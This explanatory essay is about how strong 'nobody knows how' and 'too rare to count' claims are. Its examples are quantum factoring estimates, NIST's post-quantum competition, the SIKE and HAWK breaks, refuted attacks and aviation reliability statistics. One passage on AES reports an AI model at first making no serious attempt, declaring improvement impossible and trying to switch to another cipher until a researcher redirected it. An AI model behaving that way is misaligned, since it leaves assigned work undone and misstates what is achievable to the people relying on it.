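Qubits, the units of a quantum computer, make errors far too often for such a long calculation. Designers therefore combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit, which accounts for most of the machine's size. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in that time. It assumed superconducting qubits in a flat grid, connected only to their neighbours, with errors in about one in a thousand operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate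 to under a million without assuming better hardware.

The 2025 calculation takes up to a week. Twenty million qubits for eight hours and one million for a week both come to about 7 million qubit-days, so much of the reduction in qubits comes from running a smaller machine for longer. An attacker would probably accept the longer run, because the obstacle is building the machine. Google's best-known processor had 53 working qubits in 2019, and its successor, Willow, has 105. Over those years the number of qubits an attacker would need fell twentyfold, while the processor only doubled in size and its qubits became more reliable.

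Several companies published much lower estimates in 2026. Google's figure comes from *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), and the figures for the start-up Oratomic come from *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (Physics World). *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), which also promotes post-quantum software, gives the figures for IonQ and Iceberg Quantum. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives those for the French company Alice & Bob.

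| Company and date | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 (superconducting) | minutes |
| Oratomic, March | 256-bit curve | 10,000 (neutral atoms) | 3 years |
| Oratomic, March | 256-bit curve | 26,000 (neutral atoms) | 10 days |
| Oratomic, March | RSA-2048 | 100,000 (neutral atoms) | 97 days |
| IonQ, September | 256-bit curve | 19,397 (trapped ions) | 25.7 days per attempt |
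| Iceberg Quantum, October | RSA-2048 | 72,000 | 3.7 days |
| Alice & Bob, October | RSA-2048 | 22,593 (cat qubits) | 3.14 days |
| Alice & Bob, October | 256-bit curve | 29,588 (cat qubits) | about 1 hour |

No lower figure for RSA-2048 with a practical running time seems to have appeared between the end of October and early December 2026.

### What the low estimates assume

The rows in the table describe different hypothetical machines, so they don't form a single downward trend. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) makes this point about the Alice & Bob figure and adds that the company has an obvious interest in promoting its own design. The algorithm hardly differs from Gidney's. He needs 1,399 logical qubits for RSA-2048, and Pappalardo and colleagues need 1,433. But a million physical qubits would allow about 700 for each logical qubit, whereas the Alice & Bob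 design uses about 16. Nearly all of the fortyfold reduction in physical qubits therefore depends on hardware and error correction working as the company hopes.

Qubits suffer from two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. Cat qubits strongly suppress bit flips, so the rest of the machine mainly has to correct phase flips. The headline figure depends on a typical qubit going about 100 years without a bit flip. The calculation takes three days, split into about ten runs of nearly eight hours each. Across 22,593 qubits, each run adds up to 20 years of qubit time, so even one bit flip per qubit per century would spoil some runs.

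According to Heffernan, the longest peer-reviewed time between bit flips for a cat qubit under full quantum control is 22 seconds, and the company's own preliminary results reach 44 minutes for a single qubit. The company's largest error-correction chip has 12 cat qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if bit flips came about once an hour. That is only twice as many as under the 100-year assumption, so the estimate is less fragile than that assumption makes it look, but nobody has built a machine of either size.

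Oratomic's estimates depend on an error-correcting code that needs far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit but links qubits over long distances. Neutral atoms suit this code because lasers can move them. Maria Violaris, a physicist at a competing company, told Physics World that the smallest design mostly combines things that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the faster one needs future innovation. According to Preneel, error rates are still about twice as high as they should be, and qubits need to interact over at least five times the present distance. The smallest design would take 120 years to break RSA-2048, so it is misleading to quote its 10,000 qubits without the running time.

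Google's estimate is higher but assumes less. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error rate and flat layout as the 2019 paper and needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits. Babbush and Neven say this reduces the physical qubits needed for 256-bit curves about twentyfold. Heffernan reports that the paper passed peer review in August.

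Today's machines are much too small. Google's upper figure is nearly 5,000 times Willow's 105 qubits. IBM's Condor has 1,121 qubits, and the largest array of neutral atoms has 6,100, but nobody has yet used that array for computation. Qubit counts also overstate how close these machines are to breaking RSA-2048. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that factoring an RSA-2048 number takes billions of logical operations without an error, whereas a machine without error correction can manage thousands. The record for factoring may not rise steadily from small numbers to large ones. Google's researchers warn that progress could be sudden, because it comes from overcoming particular obstacles to building larger machines.

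The published estimates may also lag behind the best private ones. Google withheld its circuits and released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the circuits exist and work without learning how to build them. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, doubted that withholding them would help for long, because other groups now know that such circuits are possible. AI systems have also begun to find more efficient circuits. Heffernan reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed a circuit for one step of the elliptic-curve attack with 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier design and 12% more qubits.

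On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption. The NSA and two other agencies also said recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't calculate a margin from them.

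### Recording messages now to read them later

The time available to an attacker depends on the goal of the attack. An attacker who wants to steal a Bitcoin payment in transit has about ten minutes, the average time a transaction takes. Google's machine would need 18 minutes, or 9 if it did half the work in advance. Alice & Bob's would need about an hour, which is too slow. Either machine would be fast enough to decrypt a message that someone has already recorded, and so would one that took months.

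Most secure connections begin with two computers using public-key cryptography to agree on a new secret key. They then encrypt everything else with a conventional cipher such as AES, which quantum computers threaten much less. But an eavesdropper who records the whole connection, including the opening exchange, can get the key once a quantum computer can break that exchange, and then read the rest. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". As with the satellite broadcasts, switching to better encryption protects only later messages.

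Shannon required a cipher to last until the message no longer matters, and both algorithms and machines improve in the meantime. A 129-digit key could keep a message secret in 1977 but not in 1994, so it was not enough for a message that would still matter then.

The amount of traffic anyone has stored is mostly secret. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Preneel cites a leaked account of an operation by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in which collectors sent back 181 million records from Yahoo and Google in the 30 days up to January 2013. That shows the capacity to collect on a large scale, but not how much encrypted traffic anyone has kept.

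The first quantum computers of this kind could decrypt only part of an archive. The Alice & Bob machine would take about an hour per key, so it could break about 8,500 elliptic-curve key exchanges a year. Its owner would have to choose which ones to break, and would presumably start with those of diplomats and weapons laboratories. An ordinary person's old messages might stay unread for many years because nobody thought them worth an hour of the machine's time.

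Preneel uses a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca to work out when an organisation has to act. Let Q be the number of years until the first large quantum computer, x the years it takes to change the encryption, and y the years for which the data must stay confidential. The latest year to start is then

2026 + Q − x − y.

With Q = 14, x = 4 and y = 10, the organisation should start in 2026. If the machine arrives in 2030 instead, Q is 4 and the organisation should have started in 2016. For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update, y is close to zero. Someone who learns to forge a signature in 2040 can't fool a computer that checked an update in 2030.

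Nobody knows Q. Preneel quotes a 2025 estimate from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, that puts it at 15 years at the conservative end. CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption* reports that some experts see a significant chance of such a machine between 2029 and 2031.

### The dates for replacing RSA and elliptic curves

NIST published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography in 2024. They specify replacements for current public-key systems, based on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently even with a quantum computer. The claim that these replacements are secure is therefore also a "no known method" claim, and researchers have broken some of the other candidates NIST considered.

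The United States had planned since 2022 to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. An executive order of 22 June 2026 brought part of that forward. Federal agencies must protect the key exchanges of their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. Putting key exchanges first makes sense under Mosca's rule, since recordings endanger them first. The remaining systems have until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. New purchases for national security systems, which that schedule excludes, must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

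The European Union's roadmap also sets 2030 for high-risk uses, with 2035 for medium-risk ones. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, to finish the most urgent work by 2031 and to complete the change by 2035. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the centre kept those dates after the warnings of late 2026. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029.

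Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop in *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that 2031 was "too late. Way too late." She has a strong case for data that must stay secret for years. Suppose an agency meets the 2030 deadline for key exchange on the last day, and a message it sent the day before must stay secret for ten years. The old encryption then has to hold until the end of 2040, which is about when a quantum computer could break it, according to BSI's conservative estimate. If such a computer arrives in 2030, as some experts think possible, the deadline comes too late to protect years of recorded traffic. The deadline would still limit the damage, since each month of earlier migration keeps another month of messages from being exposed.

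Past changes of encryption have taken 10 to 15 years, according to the NIST cryptographer Dustin Moody, quoted by CNA. Web browsers have moved faster. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, says that 73% of the human traffic on its network now uses post-quantum encryption. But that figure describes connections to Cloudflare's network, and Preneel said in June that only 3.7% of the websites' own servers behind it support the new encryption. A message can therefore have post-quantum protection from a browser to Cloudflare and travel the rest of the way under the old encryption.

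## Claims that nobody knows how

NIST's replacements for RSA and elliptic curves rest on failed searches, and Bayes' rule shows how much such a search proves.

### What a failed search proves

Let p be the probability, before the search, that no method exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find a method if there were one. If no method exists, the search is bound to fail. If one does exist, the search still fails with probability 1 − d. Bayes' rule then gives

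P(no method | search failed) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose a method is initially as likely to exist as not (p = 0.5). If a search with a 90% chance of finding an existing method (d = 0.9) fails, the probability that no method exists rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If the search had only a 20% chance (d = 0.2), the probability rises to just 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. Someone who hears only that experts tried and failed doesn't know which of these figures to use.

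Many weak searches can add up to a strong one. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding an existing method, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Their joint failure is almost as informative as the failure of the single thorough search. But teams that learned the same techniques tend to overlook the same things, so the tenth failure may add almost no evidence. The starting probability also matters. For a risky new kind of scheme with p = 0.1, even a failed search with d = 0.9 raises the probability to only 53%.

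Skill, time and good tools all raise d. It is also higher for easy methods than for hard ones, so a failed search is better evidence against simple attacks than against subtle ones. Estimating d is difficult because a failed search looks much the same from outside whether the searchers were thorough or careless. One approach is to wait several years and count the flaws they missed.

### The 69 schemes in NIST's competition

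NIST's post-quantum competition makes such a count possible. In 2017 the agency published 69 complete submissions, and cryptographers spent about a year attacking them before NIST chose the entrants for round 2 in January 2019. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, looked up what had happened to all 69 by November 2023.

Bernstein counted a scheme as broken if someone had publicly shown that the smallest version its designers proposed was easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key (AES-128). NIST estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. If it was unclear from the literature whether a scheme was broken, he counted it as unbroken, and he ignored programming errors and later revisions. The broken schemes varied widely in how easy they were to attack. An attack on Edon-K recovered the secret in less than a minute,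 whereas EMBLEM fell short of the AES-128 target by a factor of about 2⁷ and nobody could carry out the attack in practice. For 20 of the broken schemes, someone had demonstrated the attack.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
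| Of those, passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher, because a scheme counts as unbroken as long as nobody has published a clear break.

His tallies give a rough upper limit on d for the first year of review. The reviewers caught 21 of the 33 schemes now known to be breakable, or 64%. They also missed any flaws that are still undiscovered, which would make the true figure lower. If ten of the 36 unbroken schemes were also breakable, for example, d would be 21/43, or 49%, and a scheme that survived the year would have a 54% chance of being sound instead of the 75% that the table suggests.

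NIST had said that security was its most important criterion, yet the schemes it chose did worse than the ones it passed over. Bernstein calculates that choosing at random would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time. One explanation he offers is that NIST favoured fast schemes, which tend to be weaker. Another is that attackers concentrated on the schemes NIST had chosen, in which case the other 20 may have a good record partly because their d was lower. Bernstein has gone to court to get NIST's records, so he is not a neutral observer, but he listed every scheme and every attack so that others could check his count.

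He concedes that the calculation wrongly treats each break as a separate event. One paper on a particular type of code broke four of the chosen schemes, and another broke two schemes that shared a design, so the ten breaks came from six lines of attack. This makes the difference between the two groups less striking. It also means that users get little protection from choosing several similar schemes. Twelve of the 28 chosen schemes depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and a good enough lattice attack could break many of them at once.

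None of the 33 breaks was a quantum attack, although the competition was meant to find schemes that resist quantum computers. Quantum attacks may not exist for these schemes, but Bernstein also suggests that they may be very hard to find, or that NIST's rules gave cryptanalysts little reason to look. A scheme had to withstand about 2¹²⁸ conventional operations or about 2⁶⁴ quantum ones, and for nearly every submission the best known attacks were closer to the conventional target. The claim that nobody knows a quantum attack may therefore rest on a much smaller search than the claim that nobody knows any attack.

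### SIKE

SIKE was one of the ten. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the key exchange behind it in 2011. Each party takes a secret walk through a network of elliptic curves and publishes the curve where the walk ended. Each also publishes where the walk carried certain fixed points, which the other party needs to complete the exchange. Cryptographers knew that publishing these points revealed some information, but for eleven years nobody knew how to use it to recover the secret walk.

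In the summer of 2022 NIST kept SIKE for round 4 of the competition. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest recommended version in about ten minutes on one core of an ordinary processor, according to Bernstein. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had independently found a similar attack. A follow-up in 2023 broke a much larger version in 11 seconds.

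The attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 about surfaces formed by joining two elliptic curves. With the extra points, the theorem lets the attacker test a guess about one part of the walk, and so recover the walk piece by piece instead of guessing all of it at once. All the mathematics was in print before SIKE existed, and the scheme was breakable from the start. Few people knew both this theory and the cryptography, which probably kept d low for most of those eleven years. Two teams then found the attack at nearly the same time, which suggests that people with the right background could find it once they looked.

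The attack doesn't apply to every scheme based on walks between curves. The signature scheme SQIsign doesn't publish the same extra points, and it is still in NIST's competition for additional signatures, which began with a call for proposals in 2022.

### HAWK

HAWK, introduced in 2022, was in the same competition. Its public key is a scrambled description of a very simple lattice, and only the signer knows how to unscramble it. In May 2026, HAWK became one of nine schemes to reach the third round, after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. It was fast, its signatures were only 555 bytes long, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic.

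On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, had found a better attack. Finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the company's prices. The researcher in charge, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, mostly gave advice on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

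The attack uses symmetries of the lattice, which are ways to move the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who found the right kind of symmetry could recover the secret key, but had left open whether an attacker could find one. Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe how the attack finds such a symmetry as the shortest vector in another lattice, which anyone can construct from the public key. The remaining work is to find shortest vectors in dimension n/2 + 1, where n is the size parameter in the scheme's name. For HAWK-256, that dimension is 129.

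The time needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the dimension, and the new attack searches in about half the dimension that the old one did. An attack expected to take 2¹²⁸ operations would therefore take roughly 2⁶⁴. For HAWK-256, a small version, the number of operations fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and the model produced code that recovers the key. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove most of HAWK's advantage over its competitors.

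Anthropic sells access to its models and gains from impressive results, so the reaction of HAWK's designers is better evidence than the company's announcement. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* also records the withdrawal. Sophie Schmieg, who works on post-quantum cryptography at Google, said, "Basically, HAWK is dead", according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

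Other cryptographers disagreed about how much the result showed. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, points out that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well. Two of the tools are named after team members Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles. In a NIST forum post that Saarinen reproduces, Cong Ling of Imperial College London called the result "a historic moment in cryptology" and imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem that humans have designed. His own group had presented a related way of halving the dimension earlier that year.

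Ling's worst case goes far beyond the evidence from HAWK. HAWK relied on the assumed hardness of a problem too new to have the long record of failed attempts that Shannon wanted for a cipher. NIST had asked for further analysis of that assumption in May, two months before the attack. The episode still shows that two rounds of expert review had a lower d than the scheme's progress through the competition suggested. The experts had missed a new way to combine tools they already had.

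### Attacks on weakened ciphers

AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study it partly by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The resulting record of partial progress is more informative than the fact that nobody has broken the full cipher. In its other main result, the same model made the best attack of its type on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, again for about $100,000. The attack still requires the owner of the key to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take about 10¹⁵ years at a billion messages a second. Neither the old attack nor the new one works on all ten rounds.

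The early runs of this project found nothing. The model made no serious attempt at the problem and wrote that an improvement was impossible. In one message about AES, it wrote that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence." A researcher replied that the models tended not to try because they thought the problem was impossible, and that they needed a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own instructions to request new ideas. Later it tried to switch to another cipher, and the researcher told it to stay with AES. The central idea came three days after the last of these messages.

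Those early runs had a d close to zero because they did hardly any searching. Someone who saw only the results could have recorded that an advanced AI system had failed to improve on the known attacks, and counted that as evidence that AES is secure. Human researchers can make the same mistake. If a problem has a reputation for being hopeless, able people avoid it, and the lack of progress then seems to confirm the reputation.

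The claim about the full ten-round cipher has much better support, since cryptographers have attacked that cipher for more than 25 years. Anthropic reports that the model also found an attack on LEA, a much less studied cipher, reduced from 24 rounds to 13. The attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The gain on AES was a factor of less than 2¹⁰. The AES and LEA attacks are of different kinds and the LEA result is preliminary, but the far larger gain on LEA is consistent with earlier researchers having left more to find in the less studied cipher.

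Unclaimed prize money can also be weak evidence that a problem is hard. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered $10,000 for solving each of its harder challenges, which were keys for variants of McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978. The highest rating of any challenge solved by the deadline was 83. Saarinen later recovered five of the keys, rated from 129 to 252, using a method that came out of experiments with AI. Three of them took between three and seven minutes on a laptop. However, the ratings measure only the work of a blind search, and the method depends on unusual parameters that standardised McEliece does not use.

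### Announced attacks that did not work

People who rely on a no-known-method claim also have to deal with false alarms. A month before the HAWK announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described an attack that would have been far more damaging, because its running time would have grown only as a power of n instead of exponentially. The attack guesses at random until it succeeds, and the estimate of how many guesses it needs relied on four unproved assumptions about numbers. The researchers said they had not tested these assumptions and did not claim to have broken HAWK.

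Saarinen tested them within about two days, with the help of two AI models. At n = 8 he got 17 successes in 2,467 tries, and at n = 16 he got none in 51. Those 51 failures are weak evidence that the success rate fell, because there was only a 30% chance of seeing a success even if the rate had stayed the same. Better evidence came from a quantity that determines how many guesses the attack needs. If the number of guesses grew as the cube of n, as the paper claimed, doubling n should have multiplied this quantity by about eight, but it rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 360. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and Ling later acknowledged that one of the assumptions was invalid.

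A more alarming claim followed in August. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), a draft dated 31 July, announced a fast quantum method for the problem in its title. Oded Regev had shown in 2004 that solving this problem would also solve some important lattice problems. NIST's main new standards for key exchange and signatures depend on related problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) noted that the draft contained no attack on any actual standard, and that the number of samples needed for the method's first step alone grew as the 13th power of n.

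People took the claim seriously because Daniel Simon works on cryptography at Amazon Web Services and published an algorithm in 1994 that led directly to Shor's. But several of the new proofs were only sketches. Specialists, including Bernstein and a co-author of one of the results Simon relied on, worked through the paper together online and found gaps in two of its central steps. Simon acknowledged an error in one of those steps and posted a revision on 11 August.

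By 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) had shown in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that no repair to the proofs could make the algorithm work. Each quantum sample comes with a numerical label, and the algorithm uses roughly the top third of it. They proved that an algorithm of this type that keeps so little information can predict the last bit of the secret only negligibly better than chance. The method therefore either fails or takes at least about 2^(n/9) steps, which is exponential. Bernstein (2026) noted that a computer had checked the proof. Simon wrote on the paper's web page that he was evaluating the refutation, and he posted another revision in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their result.

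The refutation applies to a broad class of algorithms, so it is itself a small impossibility claim. It doesn't show that lattices are safe from quantum computers. Saarinen calls it "genuinely open" whether any fast quantum method exists for Simon's problem. The claim that nobody knows a quantum attack on lattices is therefore about as strong as it was in July, perhaps slightly stronger, since several experts spent two weeks looking for a way to make one work.

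Of these three attacks from the summer of 2026, only Anthropic's survived checking. A user who replaced a scheme at every announcement would have needlessly abandoned lattice encryption in August. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable when checking takes two days or two weeks, but checking can take longer. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code on a small key, but the seven-round AES attack requires far too much computation to run, and two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

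### Methods that somebody keeps secret

Even after a very thorough search, outsiders may not learn that a method was found, because whoever finds it may not publish it. Let r be the probability that a successful searcher publishes. If a method exists, outsiders hear nothing with probability 1 − dr, which replaces 1 − d in Bayes' rule. With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the probability that no method exists is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.275), or 65%, compared with 91% when every success is published.

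Software flaws provide some data on how long such secrets last. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and the working attacks that a private group had built on them between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock.

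For much of that time, the software's makers could honestly have said that they knew of no way to break in through these flaws. But the data came from a single group, which presumably prefers flaws that it expects others to miss, so the average for all software flaws could be much shorter. Ciphers also differ from software because a short published design gives outsiders far less to search than millions of lines of code.

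Governments have kept methods of codebreaking secret for long periods. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of similar messages. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that his colleagues had known the technique since 1974. They had designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist it, and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Users of that cipher benefited from the secret, but people designing other ciphers in those years had no warning of the attack.

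The same thing happened briefly with HAWK. Anthropic told its designers about the attack in June, and news of it reached NIST's mailing list on 28 July. Between those dates, anyone reading the public record would have concluded that nobody knew how to carry out the attack. Giving designers time to check a result before publication is normal and sensible. But if a scheme were already protecting live traffic, the same delay would leave its users exposed to anyone else who had found the attack.

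### Failed searches that ended in a proof

Some claims that nobody knows how to do something eventually become claims that it is impossible. Since antiquity, mathematicians had tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining proposed solutions. It also stopped examining perpetual motion machines and papers that claimed to double the cube or trisect the angle by the same means.

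Nobody had proved that any of these was impossible. The Academy explained that nobody who had sent in a solution in more than seventy years had understood the problems, and that their methods could not have worked even if a solution existed. If so, d was practically zero for the papers in its files, and their failure was no evidence about whether the circle could be squared. The failures of good mathematicians over two thousand years were much better evidence. The Academy's decision was still sensible, since reading the papers took time and there was almost no chance that one of them would be right.

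In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible. Given a length of 1, a straightedge and compass can produce only lengths that can be calculated from it by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and taking square roots. Every such number is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so a square of equal area would need a side of length √π, and if √π solved such an equation, π would too. Lindemann proved that π does not solve any. Pierre Wantzel had settled the other two geometrical problems in 1837, and the laws of thermodynamics ruled out perpetual motion machines.

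Some geometric constructions that nobody had managed in two thousand years turned out to be possible. Using a straightedge and compass, ancient geometers could construct regular polygons with 3, 5 and 15 sides and could double the number of sides as often as they liked, but nobody had constructed one with 17 sides. In 1796, Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that it could be done with the same tools.

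## Claims that an event is too rare to count

Constructing the 17-sided polygon was possible throughout the two thousand years in which nobody did it. Someone who claims that an event is too rare to count accepts from the start that it is possible. Aviation regulators have developed this kind of claim in more detail than almost anyone else.

### What "extremely improbable" means

Under American rules for large airliners, a failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that every such failure is "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains this to mean that nobody expects the failure to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. It also gives a numerical threshold, an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹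 per flight hour or less, though a calculated value up to three times higher may still pass.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That fits the description in words, since a failure is not expected, but it is far from impossible. Someone who hears only that engineers do not anticipate a failure could easily think the engineers have ruled it out.

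The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

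The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately rather than to the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet would fly about 10⁸ hours, so if each aircraft had 100 failure conditions that all only just met the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be ten. Real designs presumably do much better than the limit on most conditions. The FAA says that the numbers are not targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

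The FAA also doesn't accept a low calculated probability by itself. If experience shows that a failure can occur, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough. With narrow exceptions, a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. One exception is for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude "simply would not occur". Manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception, so the FAA keeps it separate from the claim of rarity, much as the IAEA separates "physically impossible" from "extremely unlikely".

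Analysts leave some risks out of the calculation. The FAA does not think anyone can yet quantify how often pilots or mechanics make mistakes. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response isn't too demanding, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly. A result of 10⁻⁹ can therefore depend on the assumption that the pilot never fails.

### How much a test without failures proves

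Suppose a system has a constant probability p of failing in each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n successes, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three". After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, whether the trials are flights, doses of a drug or test runs of an AI model.

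To support 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way, a manufacturer needs 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, or thirty times the hours that the fleet of 1,000 would fly in its 30-year life. If one failure occurred in that time, the manufacturer would need even more hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy on test would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. With ten thousand copies running together, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

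They then considered whether finding and fixing bugs would reduce the time. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs. But each remaining bug shows itself less often than the one before, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years. (That this is also the figure for the single aircraft is a coincidence.)

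Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing, they should give it a 50% chance of lasting another t hours. A system must therefore have run for 10⁹ hours without failing to have even odds of surviving another 10⁹. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that it survives the next million hours is only about 0.1%.

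An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a more favourable opinion, but such reasons are hard to find. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their reliability target. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one misses its target at 1/12. Companies also rarely know that all ten succeeded, because the target was too strict to check.

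These results limit what anyone can know before a system enters service, but highly reliable systems exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this because many switches had been running for years. Testing can also take less time if a system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years, although they doubt that many real systems combine slow use with fast tests.

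Later writers have mostly argued about how far the limit can move. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed numerical limit. They note that cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible. But the result depends on whether the simulation matches real use and whether the program that checks the answers is correct, and longer testing doesn't show either.

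### Multiplying small probabilities

Manufacturers reach 10⁻⁹ by calculation instead. If an aircraft crashes only when three devices fail in the same hour, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing in that hour, the probability of a crash in that hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to support the figure for each device. The multiplication is valid only if the devices fail independently, so the FAA tells manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a fire, a leak or a maintenance error.

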